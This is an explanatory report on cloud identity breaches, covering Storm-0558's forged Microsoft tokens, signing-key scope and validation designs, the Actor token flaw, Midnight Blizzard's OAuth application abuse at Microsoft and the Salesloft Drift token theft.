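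In November 2023 Microsoft told the Board that it had realised soon after publication that its account was wrong on an essential point. It had never found a crash dump that contained the key. The public did not learn this until 12 March 2024, when Microsoft added a correction above the original text. Microsoft now said that the race condition could have affected whether a snapshot left the signing environment, but not whether the snapshot contained the key. It also withdrew the suggestion that moving such snapshots was standard practice in 2021. Its rules had not prohibited the practice, so it could have happened.

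This route was possible, but there was no evidence that anyone had used it. Microsoft still kept as its "leading hypothesis" that operational errors had let the key out of the signing environment, and that the group had then reached it in the debugging environment through the engineer's account. The hypothesis is consistent with the group's presence in Microsoft's network in 2021, its search for information about identity systems, and the account's access to the debugging environment. But the Board saw no evidence that the key had ever left the signing environment, and it reported that Microsoft had come to consider the crash dump no more probable than other explanations.

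Microsoft told the Board that it connected the two incidents because the 2021 break-in was the only other known intrusion by this group into its network. That is a reason to look there first, but it is weak evidence that the key was stolen then, since Microsoft missed the engineer's compromised device and could have missed other intrusions too. If the group did take the key in 2021, it had the key for about two years before the first known forgery, and nobody has explained what it did with the key in that time. The Board also noted that the intruders might have taken other keys or sensitive data.

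Microsoft has published no better explanation since. In April 2025 Charlie Bell, its executive vice president for security, still referred to "attack vectors that we suspect the actor used" when he announced new protections for the signing keys, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing with Azure Confidential VMs Following Storm-0558 Breach*. As of June 2026, Microsoft had added nothing to its account of the theft since the March 2024 correction.

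### What would have stopped the intrusion

The Board could say much more about preventing the intrusion than about preventing the theft of the key. It named several measures that Microsoft had not taken and that would have made a difference in 2023, however the thief got the key.

Key rotation would have prevented the intrusion in the form it took. If Microsoft had kept rotating consumer keys by hand and removing the old ones, or had finished automating the work, the 2016 key would no longer have worked by 2023. If Microsoft had removed the key in March 2021 as planned, it would have been gone before the mail system began using the joint list in 2022 and could never have opened enterprise mail. Rotation would not have prevented the theft, however, and the intruders might have returned to the same place to steal the replacement key. Microsoft cannot rule this out without knowing where they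 found the first one.

The Board gave an alert on key age the same credit, which seems generous, because an alert works only if somebody acts on it. Some people at Microsoft already knew about this key, because they had scheduled its removal and then postponed it. Repeated warnings to a senior manager might have forced a decision, but Microsoft could also have kept postponing the removal.

If the mail system had validated tokens correctly, the 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce Departments, would have been safe, but the personal accounts would still have been exposed. The stolen key was genuine for those accounts, so tokens forged with it would have passed every check. Some of the accounts belonged to current and former officials, whose private mail would also interest a foreign intelligence service. The group might even have kept access to them for longer, because the State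 Department's security team discovered the intrusion by monitoring its own enterprise mailboxes, and Hotmail users have no such team.

Microsoft could also have looked for tokens that its own systems had not issued. The Board thought that such a check would probably have allowed Microsoft to stop or detect the intrusion by itself. A system that refuses unknown tokens stops the first forgery, in personal and enterprise accounts alike, while one that only raises an alarm lets the attacker take some mail before anybody responds. If either system relies on some peculiarity of genuine tokens, a careful forger can study real ones and copy it. A record of every token issued is much harder to get around. Other cloud providers were already using such designs in 2023.

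An even simpler test may have been to look for new tokens signed with the 2016 key. Microsoft no longer meant to sign new tokens with it, so if its systems had really stopped doing so, any such token was forged. Microsoft used this reasoning to search its logs for the group's activity after it revoked the key.

The Board also criticised Microsoft for not discovering the compromised device before it connected to the corporate network. Finding it would have prevented the 2021 break-in, but it would have protected the mailboxes in 2023 only if the group stole the key during that break-in, which nobody has shown.

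### Who Storm-0558 is

Microsoft has since renamed the group Antique Typhoon. It says the group is based in China and spies mostly on American and European governments, media companies, think tanks, telecommunications firms and people connected with Taiwan or the Uyghurs. The FBI and CISA judged that the 2023 campaign was consistent with a sophisticated state actor. The Board traced the group's activity back to about 2000.

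It also reported a link to two of the best-known intrusions of the period. In Operation Aurora, in 2009, hackers broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. They looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the keys for login cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. In 2011, intruders at the security company RSA stole secret keys behind SecurID, a device that tens of millions of people used to get a changing code as a second factor.

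The evidence linking Storm-0558 to Aurora and the RSA theft is thinner than the Board's summary suggests. After the 2023 intrusion became public, Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks state hackers, connected "at least one entity tied to this threat actor" to the group behind both operations. The Board did not say what this entity was. Google explained its reasoning in a private briefing, and for the RSA theft the Board cited an unnamed source. Yet the Board wrote in its summary that the industry links Storm-0558 to both operations, and in its findings it counted them as earlier attempts by the same actor. Microsoft is highly confident that Storm-0558 is a distinct group that overlaps only minimally with other Chinese groups it tracks.

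The entity could be a member who moved from one team to another, and a shared member would not mean that one organisation carried out both operations, which were 14 years apart. Some connection is plausible, but the public record does not show how close it is.

Much of the Board's criticism of Microsoft holds even without the link to the 2009 attack. After Google disclosed that attack in January 2010, every large cloud provider could know that state hackers were hunting for login code and signing keys. According to the Board, the other major providers changed their identity systems in response, while Microsoft did not give enough priority to rebuilding its older ones.

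### The Board's verdict and Microsoft's response

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It reached this view because Microsoft had made a series of avoidable errors, lacked controls that its competitors had, and learned of the forgeries from a customer. The Board accepted that any one of these failings might be understandable, but thought together they showed that Microsoft had put too little weight on security and risk.

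The Board was also troubled by how long Microsoft left its explanation of the theft uncorrected. Microsoft told the Board that the errors in the September post were "not material". The Board disagreed, because a company that does not know how it lost a key cannot know whether it has fixed the weakness, and customers who believed the crash-dump account could not judge that risk. Microsoft issued its correction only after the Board had asked about it repeatedly, and a week after telling the Board that one was coming.

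This is the strongest part of the case about culture. Even a careful company can miss a technical error, but here senior people knew that a public statement about a serious theft was wrong and waited about half a year to say so. The comparison with other providers is also persuasive, because it shows that the missing controls were practical. The Board's use of the Midnight Blizzard break-in, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, is less persuasive, because the Board had not investigated it and could say little about its causes.

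The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for security reforms with dates, and hold senior managers to it. It also asked them to consider giving security work priority over new cloud features until the company had made substantial security improvements. Bill Gates had written to all Microsoft staff in 2002 that they must choose security over new features, and the Board thought the company had drifted away from this principle.

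Adam Shostack, who writes on software security, called the report a "well-earned rebuke" in Shostack + Friends' *CSRB Report on Microsoft* and argued that the Board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt. Rob Joyce, who had sat on the Board for the NSA, gave Microsoft more credit. In *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), he saw significant effort at the company to replace outdated technology and strengthen the basics.

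Microsoft responded mainly with the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme announced in November 2023, four months before the Board finished its review. By then it had already repaired the validation flaw and replaced its other consumer and enterprise signing keys. It later moved the consumer signing service to more isolated machines, and in April 2025 it published a progress report on the initiative. The Trump administration had dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, according to a news report listed in the Wikipedia article *Cyber Safety Review Board*, so they could not officially assess the progress report.

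## How far one signing key reaches, and the checks that limit it

Storm-0558 could read government mail with a consumer key because key scope and token validation are separate safeguards handled by different parties. When the identity provider creates a key, it sets the key's scope, meaning the customers and services the key is meant to cover. Each relying service later validates the tokens it receives, and a key's scope has no effect at a service that does not check it.

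Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires providers to limit each signing key to the "lowest reasonable level", such as one tenant, one customer or a set of customers. A key made for one segment must not work in another, because a provider may guard the keys for its commercial customers less closely than those for its government customers. The draft separately requires services to confirm the validity, source and integrity of every token before they grant access.

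### One theft under three designs

Suppose a fictional cloud company, Larkfield, has 12,000 business customers: 5,000 in Europe, 4,000 in the Americas and 3,000 in Asia. A thief copies the key that signs tokens for one of the European customers, the Alder Institute. How many customers the thief can reach depends on how Larkfield has divided its keys and whether its services check each key's scope.

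| Larkfield's design | Keys to manage | Customers exposed if services check scope | Customers exposed if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global key | 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| One key per region | 3 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| One key per customer | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 |

With a global key, the scope check makes no difference because every customer is in scope. Regional keys protect the 7,000 customers outside Europe. With per-customer keys, a thief who wanted to read mail at 22 organisations, as Storm-0558 did, would need 22 keys.

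In the last column, Larkfield's services accept any Larkfield key for any customer, so dividing the keys doesn't limit what each one can reach. Microsoft had likewise divided its keys into consumer and enterprise keys, but Exchange Online accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for enterprise accounts.

The table also assumes that the thief gets only one key. If Larkfield keeps all 12,000 keys in one place and the thief copies them all, he can again reach every customer. Separate keys limit the damage only if the provider stores them so that stealing one does not make it easy to steal the rest.

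Per-customer keys also take more work. Larkfield has to create, publish and replace 12,000 of them, and each service has to find the right one for every token. Software can do this for businesses, but a key for each personal account is harder to justify when a provider has hundreds of millions of accounts. The Board recommended per-customer keys only "in some cases". A provider could instead divide personal accounts into, say, 100 groups with a key each, so that one stolen key would expose about 1% of the accounts.

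### An organisation's own key and a provider's shared key

An AD FS signing key covers one organisation but many services, which may belong to competing cloud companies. A provider's shared key covers many customers, but only at services that accept that provider's tokens.

An attacker gains more from stealing a signing key that works across many organisations. The SolarWinds intruders needed a separate key for each victim, while Storm-0558 used one key for all 22 organisations it compromised.

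An organisation is not necessarily safer with its own key. A large provider can employ specialists to guard a signing key, whereas a small institute may keep its key on a server that one busy administrator looks after. For a spy who wants one agency's mail, that server may be the easier target. But an organisation that loses its own key can itself investigate the server and replace the key. The victims of Storm-0558 could do neither, and most of them depended on Microsoft to tell them they had been breached.

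When a provider holds a separate signing key for each customer, each key works for only one customer and has professional protection. This gives customers no more control, because they still have to trust the provider to notice and respond to a theft.

An identity provider can also limit a key's reach to one service. Most systems sign tokens with a private key and check them with a public one, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe an alternative in which the provider shares a different secret key with each service, and that key is used both to sign and to check tokens. A thief who steals the payroll system's key can then forge tokens only for payroll. Their draft generally advises against this design because shared keys are harder to rotate, scale poorly to many services and must be kept secret at both ends.

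### What else could the consumer key open?

Microsoft said in July 2023 that Storm-0558 had used forged tokens only for mail, and wrote in its analysis of 14 July that "no other environment was impacted". A week later, Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key* argued that the same key could have given access to many other applications, including customers' own.

Wiz used public records to identify the stolen key. Microsoft publishes several lists of public keys, each for a different type of application, so that services can check signatures. Old copies of these lists in the Internet Archive showed that one key, present since at least 2016, had disappeared between 27 June and 5 July 2023. Its fingerprint, a short code that identifies a key, matched the one Microsoft had given for the stolen key. The key's certificate had expired on 4 April 2021, but the key stayed on the list for another two years.

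Wiz then worked out which applications relied on the lists that contained this key.

| Type of application | Could a thief with the key have signed in, according to Wiz? |
|---|---|
| Accepts only personal accounts, such as the consumer version of OneDrive | Yes, as any personal user |
| Accepts both personal and work accounts | Yes, as any personal user, and as a work user if the application skipped the issuer check |
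| Accepts work accounts from many organisations | Only if its owner had set it to use the joint list of consumer and enterprise keys |
| Accepts work accounts from one organisation | No |
| Uses the older version 1.0 of Microsoft's token system | No |

The issuer check in the second row lets an application enforce key scope. Beside each public key in the joint list, Microsoft publishes the issuer that the key may sign for. An application should compare this with the issuer named in the token. If a token names the Alder Institute as its issuer but is signed with a consumer key, the comparison fails. The check is Microsoft's own extension to the OpenID Connect standard, so a developer who followed only the standard would not have known to make it. Wiz feared that many applications lacked it, and counted millions that were potentially vulnerable.

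Microsoft responded that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild", according to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*. This is consistent with Wiz's analysis, which examined what the key could do rather than what the intruders had done with it. Microsoft had also worked with Wiz on the technical accuracy of Wiz's post.

Microsoft's answer is good evidence about its own services because Microsoft had searched its logs for tokens signed with the stolen key. It had also obtained the program Storm-0558 used to sign tokens for Outlook on the web, which is consistent with an operation targeting email.

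The same answer is much less informative about customers' applications. An application that checks a signature with a downloaded public key does not contact Microsoft, so a forged sign-in there would leave no record at Microsoft. The application's owner might have a record, but Wiz found that most owners did not log which key had signed a token. As a result, nobody could check many of these applications for forged sign-ins.

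The Board largely confirmed Wiz's account of what the key could do. It found that Storm-0558 could have used the key on other applications, both Microsoft's and outside ones, that accepted personal accounts by design or validated tokens badly. It also recorded that Microsoft was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the intruders had reached only Exchange Online. CISA, which reviewed Microsoft's public statements, wanted a clearer account of what else the key allowed.

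The group probably used the key only to reach mail in this campaign, judging by its interests and Microsoft's logs. But some customers had good reason to check their own applications, and Microsoft's first statements did little to prompt them. Revoking the key would not necessarily have removed an intruder, who could have used a forged sign-in to create access keys within the application. An application with an old copy of Microsoft's list of trusted keys would also have kept trusting the stolen key until it downloaded a new list.

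### How Google, Amazon and Oracle limit forgery

The Board described three designs that make a provider less dependent on keeping one signing key secret. It based these descriptions on the companies' own briefings. The Board recommended that CISA check each year which security practices the major providers had adopted and publish the results, including any refusal to answer.

**Google's record of issued tokens.** After the Aurora break-in, Google rebuilt its identity system to use stateful tokens wherever possible. When a provider issues a stateful token, it records the token's number in a database, and a service accepts the token only if it finds that record. If a forger with the Alder Institute's signing key writes a token in Mara's name with a made-up number, the signature is correct, but the storage service refuses the token because the number isn't in the database. To stop a forger who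 copies a real token's number, the record must also show whose token it was and what it allowed.

This blocks forgery with a stolen provider key even if every other field in the token is correct. It does not block a stolen token, because the provider issued that token, but the record does let the provider cancel it immediately. According to Biometric Update, the final NIST guidance accepts that when services check tokens on their own, cancelling a token everywhere is not always possible.

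Checking tokens against a central record requires a database lookup each time, and the database has to be available whenever anyone wants to work. Google kept some stateless tokens, which services check without a central record, and shortened their validity period.

The design also does not extend to outside services. If Mara signs in to another company's survey site with her cloud account, the site cannot look in the provider's database. A provider could in principle answer queries from outsiders, but the site would then stop working whenever the provider did not respond. The Board, however, said that the approach was not possible for outside services. The design does not stop Golden SAML either, because the institute's own AD FS server issues the assertions and the cloud provider has no record of them to compare.

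**Amazon's signed requests.** Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives each user or role its own secret key. The customer's software uses this key to derive narrower signing keys and signs each request with one of them, without sending the secret key or a bearer token. If the Alder Institute's backup program asks to read a file, the signature authorises only that action, and an attacker who copies the request can at most repeat it.

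No single key in this design can sign requests for all customers, so a theft like the one at Microsoft would expose only one user or role. The design also removes the token that an eavesdropper might copy. That would have saved investigators time in 2023, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, following early advice from Microsoft, suspected that the intruders were stealing tokens from victims' phones. The agency spent its first two days collecting as many devices as it could.

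Request signing leaves some of the work to customers, whose software must sign every request and who must keep their secret keys safe. A thief who takes the backup program's secret key can sign new requests as that program. Signing also starts only after a user or program has a key. Reiner's forged assertions worked against Amazon's cloud because they came in at the earlier step, where Amazon decides which role a person from another organisation may take. A signed request to AWS also does not tell another company's website who Mara is, so she still needs an ordinary sign-in token there.

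Oracle requires each customer's tenancy (its term for a tenant) to have its own public and private key pair, and the customer signs its requests with the private key. A thief who steals the Alder Institute's private key can make requests only in the institute's name. Oracle can check signatures with the public keys, so a thief who copies its list of them cannot use it to sign requests.

Like Amazon's design, Oracle's moves much of the work to the customer, and an organisation that is careless with its private key can lose everything the key is allowed to access. The key covers a whole tenancy rather than one user, so the loss could be larger than under Amazon's design. Oracle's design protects requests made to Oracle, but an outside service that only needs to identify a user would still need a signed token.

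All three designs are strongest inside one company's cloud, where the same company issues the credentials and runs the services. Federation connects separate companies, whose services still have to rely on signed tokens, correct key scope and careful validation. NIST's final guidance focuses on this case. It covers tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one, and treats other designs as largely outside its scope, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026).

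For signed tokens, the Board also recommended that a provider use the same validation library in all its services. Microsoft had several, which made it harder to validate tokens consistently and to repair the flaw quickly. A mistake in a common library affects every service at once, but a company can test and repair one library much more thoroughly than many. A common library is therefore the better choice, but only if it checks scope by default. Microsoft's library did not do this until the day after the company disclosed the intrusion.

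### A validation failure without a stolen key

In July 2025 Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found that he could act as an administrator in other organisations' Entra ID tenants with a token he had requested in his own test tenant. He had not stolen a key; Microsoft's own system had issued and signed the token, and the failure was in a service that received it (Mollema, 2025, *One Token to rule them all*).

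Microsoft's services sometimes need to act for a user when they call one another. If Mara does something in her mail that requires information from the institute's directory, the mail service has to request it on her behalf. Microsoft used an undocumented type of credential, called an Actor token, for these requests. The Actor token was signed and named the tenant Microsoft had issued it for. The mail service put it inside a second, unsigned token that named the user and the user's tenant.

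The unsigned outer token was safe only if the receiving service checked that it named the same tenant as the signed token inside it. A signed token from the Alder Institute's tenant should allow the mail service to act only for people at the institute. But Azure AD Graph, an old interface for reading and changing a tenant's directory, did not make this check. Anyone who could obtain an Actor token in their own tenant could therefore name a user in another tenant, and the interface would treat the request as that user's.

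An attacker who named a global administrator in a token could have created accounts, granted permissions and then entered the victim's mail, files and cloud servers. Customers had no setting that would have protected them, since Microsoft's Conditional Access rules did not apply to these tokens. Mollema tested the flaw only between tenants he was authorised to access, so his claim that it worked against almost any tenant in the world is an inference. The inference is sound because all tenants shared the same interface, and Microsoft treated the flaw as critical. The Stack reported a severity score of 9 out of 10.

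| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | Mollema reports the flaw to Microsoft |
| 17 July | Microsoft repairs the interface worldwide |
| 6 August | Microsoft stops customers' credentials from obtaining Actor tokens for this interface |
| 4 September | Microsoft publishes the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 |
| 17 September | Mollema publishes his explanation |

Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had abused the flaw, according to Mollema. Microsoft has not said publicly what those records contain, so it is unclear how much this proves. Customers can check very little themselves, because neither issuing an Actor token nor reading a directory through the old interface left a log. Changes to a tenant usually left a record that oddly combined an administrator's account name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, and Mollema published a search for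 this pattern. A customer who finds nothing can be fairly confident that nobody used the flaw to change its settings, but not that nobody read its directory.

Microsoft told customers in its notice that they did not need to do anything. SecurityWeek thought this disguised the seriousness of the flaw, which could have done immense harm in the hands of a hostile state. The instruction was correct, since Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. Publishing the notice was also in line with the Board's 2024 recommendation that cloud providers disclose validation flaws even if customers have nothing to fix. But a customer who read only the notice would not have known to search its records for earlier changes.

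Mollema blamed the design of Actor tokens as well as the missing check. The tokens lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. After the repairs, Microsoft's internal services could still use them, and Microsoft had not said how many services did.

A record of issued tokens would not have stopped this attack by itself, because Microsoft had issued the Actor token and it would have been in the record. The service would still have had to detect that the token belonged to a different tenant.

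Per-customer keys could have stopped the attack if the interface had chosen the public key according to the tenant named in the request. A token signed with the key for Mollema's test tenant would then have failed the signature check at the Alder Institute, even without a separate check on the tenant. Some Microsoft customers may have had similar protection, because Microsoft's separate national clouds have their own signing keys. Mollema thought a token from the ordinary cloud was unlikely to work there, but he had no access to test it. He also suspected that tenants within the same national cloud were still exposed to one another.

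## Midnight Blizzard's use of OAuth applications at Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard read the mail of Microsoft's senior leaders by taking control of applications that had rights in Microsoft's corporate tenant. Microsoft's identity system issued tokens to those applications as it would to any others, so the group did not need to steal a signing key or find a flaw in token validation. Because the tokens were genuine, a record of issued tokens like Google's would have contained them all. The intrusion was possible because somebody had given a test application very broad rights, and Microsoft had left a guessable password on a test account from which an intruder could reach that application.

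### One application in two tenants

Suppose the Alder Institute has two tenants. The main one holds the staff's accounts, mail and files. The IT staff set up the other years ago to try out software, and it contains only a few test accounts. Entra ID keeps the two as separate as the tenants of two unrelated customers. A developer in the test tenant writes a program that archives old mail, and the institute wants to try it on real mailboxes.

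The archiver needs a record in each tenant. Its app registration, in the tenant where the developer created it, is the master record and holds the secrets or certificates that the program uses to prove its identity. Its service principal is its account in a tenant that uses it, and holds its rights there. Consent is a user's or administrator's approval of the access an application asks for, and it creates the service principal if the tenant does not have one. The right to read every mailbox is an application permission, like the backup program's right to read every file.

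| Step | Test tenant | Main tenant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer registers the archiver and gives it a secret | The archiver has no account yet |
| 2 | No change | An administrator consents to the archiver, and Entra ID creates its service principal |
| 3 | No change | The administrator grants the service principal permission to read every mailbox |
| 4 | The archiver presents the secret from its app registration | Entra ID issues a token for the service principal, and the mail service opens the mailboxes |

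A secret kept in the test tenant therefore gives access to mail in the main tenant. An intruder who takes over a test account that can add secrets to the app registration can carry out step 4 without a password or second factor in the main tenant. The service principal keeps its permission even if the institute abandons the trial and forgets the archiver.

Much commercial software works the same way. A supplier registers its product in its own tenant, and each customer consents to it. Some of these products need powerful rights. In *Microsoft Breach*, an analysis for the security firm SpecterOps, Robbins (2024) cites the identity companies Okta and Quest as suppliers whose applications use such rights legitimately.

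Users cannot consent to more access than they have themselves. Mara can let an application read her own mail, but only an administrator can let it read everyone's. An organisation can also allow only administrators to give consent. According to a security professional quoted by The Stack, Entra ID did not do this by default, so any user could register applications and approve some kinds of access.

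### From a guessed password to executives' mail

Microsoft (2024) disclosed the intrusion on 19 January, a week after detecting it. It said then that the group had used a test account's permissions to reach corporate mail, and did not mention applications. On 25 January Microsoft published a fuller sequence:

1. Starting in late November 2023, the group tried likely passwords on a small number of accounts. It guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant, and the account had no second factor.
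2. The group then found and took over an old test application that had "elevated access" to Microsoft's corporate environment.
3. It created additional OAuth applications.
4. It created a new user account and used it to consent to those applications in the corporate environment.
5. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online.
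6. It signed in to Exchange Online through the new applications and collected mail.

The new user's consent brought the new applications into the corporate tenant, which takes no special rights. An ordinary user could not give them access to everyone's mail, so the intruders used the old test application to do that. The new applications were then in the same position as the Alder Institute's archiver, except that the intruders held their secrets.

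The group could probably have given the mailbox role to the old test application and used it directly. Microsoft explained that intruders create applications partly to keep their access if they lose the account they started with. Robbins gave a similar explanation in The Stack, and also suspected that the group wanted to draw less attention to the old application while copying mail.

### What the old test application was allowed to do

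Microsoft did not explain what "elevated access" meant, so outside analysts had to infer it. Robbins started from Microsoft's statement that the old application had granted the mailbox role to the new ones. Entra ID lets a program do this only if it has one of a few rights, which he listed as three administrator roles and two application permissions. Each is enough to take over a whole tenant, so he concluded that the intruders had complete control of Microsoft's corporate tenant.

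| Question | What Microsoft stated | What Robbins inferred |
|---|---|---|
| How did the group take over the old application? | It "compromised" the application | It added its own credential to the app registration |
| What could the old application do? | It had "elevated access" to the corporate environment | It had rights equivalent to a global administrator's |
| Where did the group create the new applications? | Not stated | In the test tenant or another tenant under its control |
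| How much mail was within reach? | The group accessed a "very small percentage" of corporate accounts | Every employee's mailbox |

The inference about the old application's power is strong because it relies only on Microsoft's statement and the published rules of Entra ID. It is much less certain which right the application had. Robbins thought it was most likely a permission that lets a program grant permissions to any program, including itself. But he also said the administrator roles would explain everything the group did, and he gave little reason for preferring one explanation to the other.

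He first told The Stack that the group had created the new applications in the corporate tenant, but later wrote that their location was unknown and did not matter. Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment* and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also describe a move from the test tenant to the corporate one. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they all worked from Microsoft's post.

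The entries in the last row of the table are consistent because Microsoft counted the mailboxes that the group opened, while Robbins described those it could have opened. According to Microsoft, the group was at first looking for information about itself, which would explain why it opened so few.

Microsoft has not said who gave the old application its rights in the corporate tenant, or why. Splunk's *Hunting M365 Invaders* concludes that the rights probably existed before the attack, and calls this a frequent problem because organisations often give programs more access than they need. Microsoft advised customers to review every application that could read mail without a signed-in user, and to remove permissions that were no longer needed. It also noted that Exchange Online can restrict an application to particular mailboxes. With that restriction, the Alder Institute could have limited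 its archiver test to five volunteers' mail.

### What the intruders took, and what they did with it

The group copied emails and attached documents from senior leaders and from staff in the cybersecurity, legal and other departments. Emails about the group itself could show a spy service how Microsoft tracked the group. The intruders had been active for about seven weeks when Microsoft removed them from the mailboxes. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), its first filing about the intrusion to the US financial regulator, the SEC, gives the approximate date of removal as 13 January.

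On 19 January 2024, Microsoft said it had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had reached source code, customer environments, production systems or AI systems. On 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had used information from the stolen mail to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft said it still had no evidence that the group had compromised the customer-facing systems it hosted. It did not mention AI systems in the March post.

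The stolen mail also contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft. Suppose an administrator at the Alder Institute had once emailed a storage password to Microsoft's support staff to get a fault fixed. Even after losing access to Microsoft's mailboxes, the thieves could still have used that password until the institute learned that the email had been stolen and changed it. Microsoft said that the group was trying to use such secrets and that it was contacting customers as it found them. The group had also increased some of its activity, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold between January and February.

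Microsoft amended its SEC filing on the same day, describing the attack as "ongoing" and warning that further unauthorised access might occur. It said the incident had not materially affected its operations, and that it had not yet determined that the incident was reasonably likely to materially affect its finances.

Some of the stolen mail was correspondence with US government agencies. CISA responded with an emergency directive, an order that federal civilian agencies must obey. It first sent the order to agencies on 2 April, according to CISA, and published it on 11 April. CISA's *ED 24-02* calls the theft a "grave and unacceptable risk" to agencies and sets out what they had to do:

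- Agencies that knew or suspected that a password, token or key had leaked had to deal with it immediately.
- By 30 April those agencies also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, switch off applications they no longer used, and review the affected accounts' activity.
- Every agency whose mail the group had taken had to identify the full content of that mail and assess the harm, also by 30 April.

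Because agencies had to examine all the stolen mail, they did not have to rely only on Microsoft's search for secrets. CISA still depended on Microsoft for the list of stolen emails, which the company had agreed to provide, because the directive did not bind private companies. It also did not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. CISA (2024) acknowledged that other organisations might also have had mail stolen, but they had to arrange their own response.

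CISA closed ED 24-02 in January 2026 along with nine other directives, including its 2020 order on SolarWinds, according to a list published by HSToday. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that agencies had either completed the required work or now had to do it under a standing directive on known software flaws. ED 24-02 concerned leaked secrets rather than a software flaw, so agencies had presumably completed the work.

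### The SVR's record

The US and British governments identify Midnight Blizzard as the SVR, the Russian service behind the SolarWinds campaign. Microsoft formerly called the group Nobelium, and other security firms call it APT29, Cozy Bear or UNC2452. Microsoft traces the group's espionage back to early 2018 and says it mainly targets governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT suppliers in the United States and Europe.

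The SolarWinds campaign began with a tampered software update, and the Midnight Blizzard campaign began with a guessed password. In both, the intruders then exploited sign-in arrangements that the victims had set up themselves, and took mail. In 2020 Microsoft had warned customers that the intruders might misuse their applications, and three years later the same intelligence service took over one of Microsoft's own.

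Midnight Blizzard had other targets in this period. Hewlett Packard Enterprise told the SEC that the group had stolen data from several of its departments, according to IndustryWeek's *Microsoft Hacked by the Russians* (2024). Microsoft said it had found the group "targeting" other organisations and had begun to notify them, but did not say how many the group had breached.

### Was it basic negligence?

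IndustryWeek accused Microsoft of failing to apply "very basic cybersecurity protections". In *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier said of the test account, "This is nutty." According to The Stack, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, wrote on LinkedIn that calling the tenant "legacy" was "a dodge". He argued that, whatever its age, the tenant had access to production systems until a few weeks earlier, and Microsoft had a duty to secure it. Stamos worked for SentinelOne, which competes with Microsoft.

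Microsoft replied that if the same team set up the tenant today, mandatory company policy would ensure that it had a second factor. This is probably true, and a second factor would have stopped an intruder who had only a guessed password. But Microsoft was describing new tenants, and the old one was still running in November 2023 without the protection that Microsoft by then considered essential. Microsoft came close to admitting this on 19 January, when it promised to apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, even if this disrupted the business.

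Requiring a second factor on the test account would not have removed the old application's permissions, and anyone who found another way into the test tenant could still have used them.

The group did show skill. It made few password guesses to avoid locking accounts, and it sent them through home internet connections whose addresses changed constantly and also carried ordinary people's traffic. A 2025 Cloud Security Alliance review of the case describes these precautions and the test account's elevated access. The group also knew Entra ID well enough to get from a forgotten application to the leadership's mail. These abilities made the intrusion hard to notice, but they would have been of little use if Microsoft had required a second factor or deleted the application.

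The charge of negligence is mostly right, because Microsoft knew that this group abused applications and had told its customers so. But its products had no vulnerability, in the sense that Entra ID did what administrators had configured it to do. Stamos thought that Entra ID was so complex that administrators could not easily see which accounts and applications had access to which others. If he is right, many other organisations probably have applications like Microsoft's, and part of the fault is in the product's design. The Stack similarly argued that if a company with Microsoft's money and security staff can overlook such a tenant, anyone can.

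### Salesloft Drift: tokens stolen from a supplier

In August 2025 thieves used a connected application to take data from far more organisations. Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. Many of its customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, so Drift held OAuth tokens for each customer's data. The thieves copied those tokens.

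The attackers first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code, between March and June, according to The Hacker News (2025). They then moved to Drift's systems in Amazon's cloud and obtained the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group Google calls UNC6395 exported large volumes of records from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. The group then searched the records for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers had typed such secrets into support cases, much as Microsoft's customers had put them in emails. Google found no flaw in Salesforce itself.

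On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft's alert that day told customers to reconnect the application but, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out, did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. Salesloft also wrongly said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google reported that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

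Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that were "potentially impacted", while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers", according to The Hacker News (2025). By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them. The true number is probably between 22 and Google's figure, because Google's figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing and the 22 exclude any victim that did not come forward. Several of the affected companies, including Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products.

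Drift's customers and Microsoft had both trusted an application that needed no user to sign in. The Drift thieves copied tokens that Salesforce had issued to a legitimate application, so they had only the rights that customers had given Drift. In Google Workspace, they could open only the mailboxes connected to Drift. Midnight Blizzard could reach more because it had its own applications, to which Microsoft issued new tokens, and it could grant those applications new rights.

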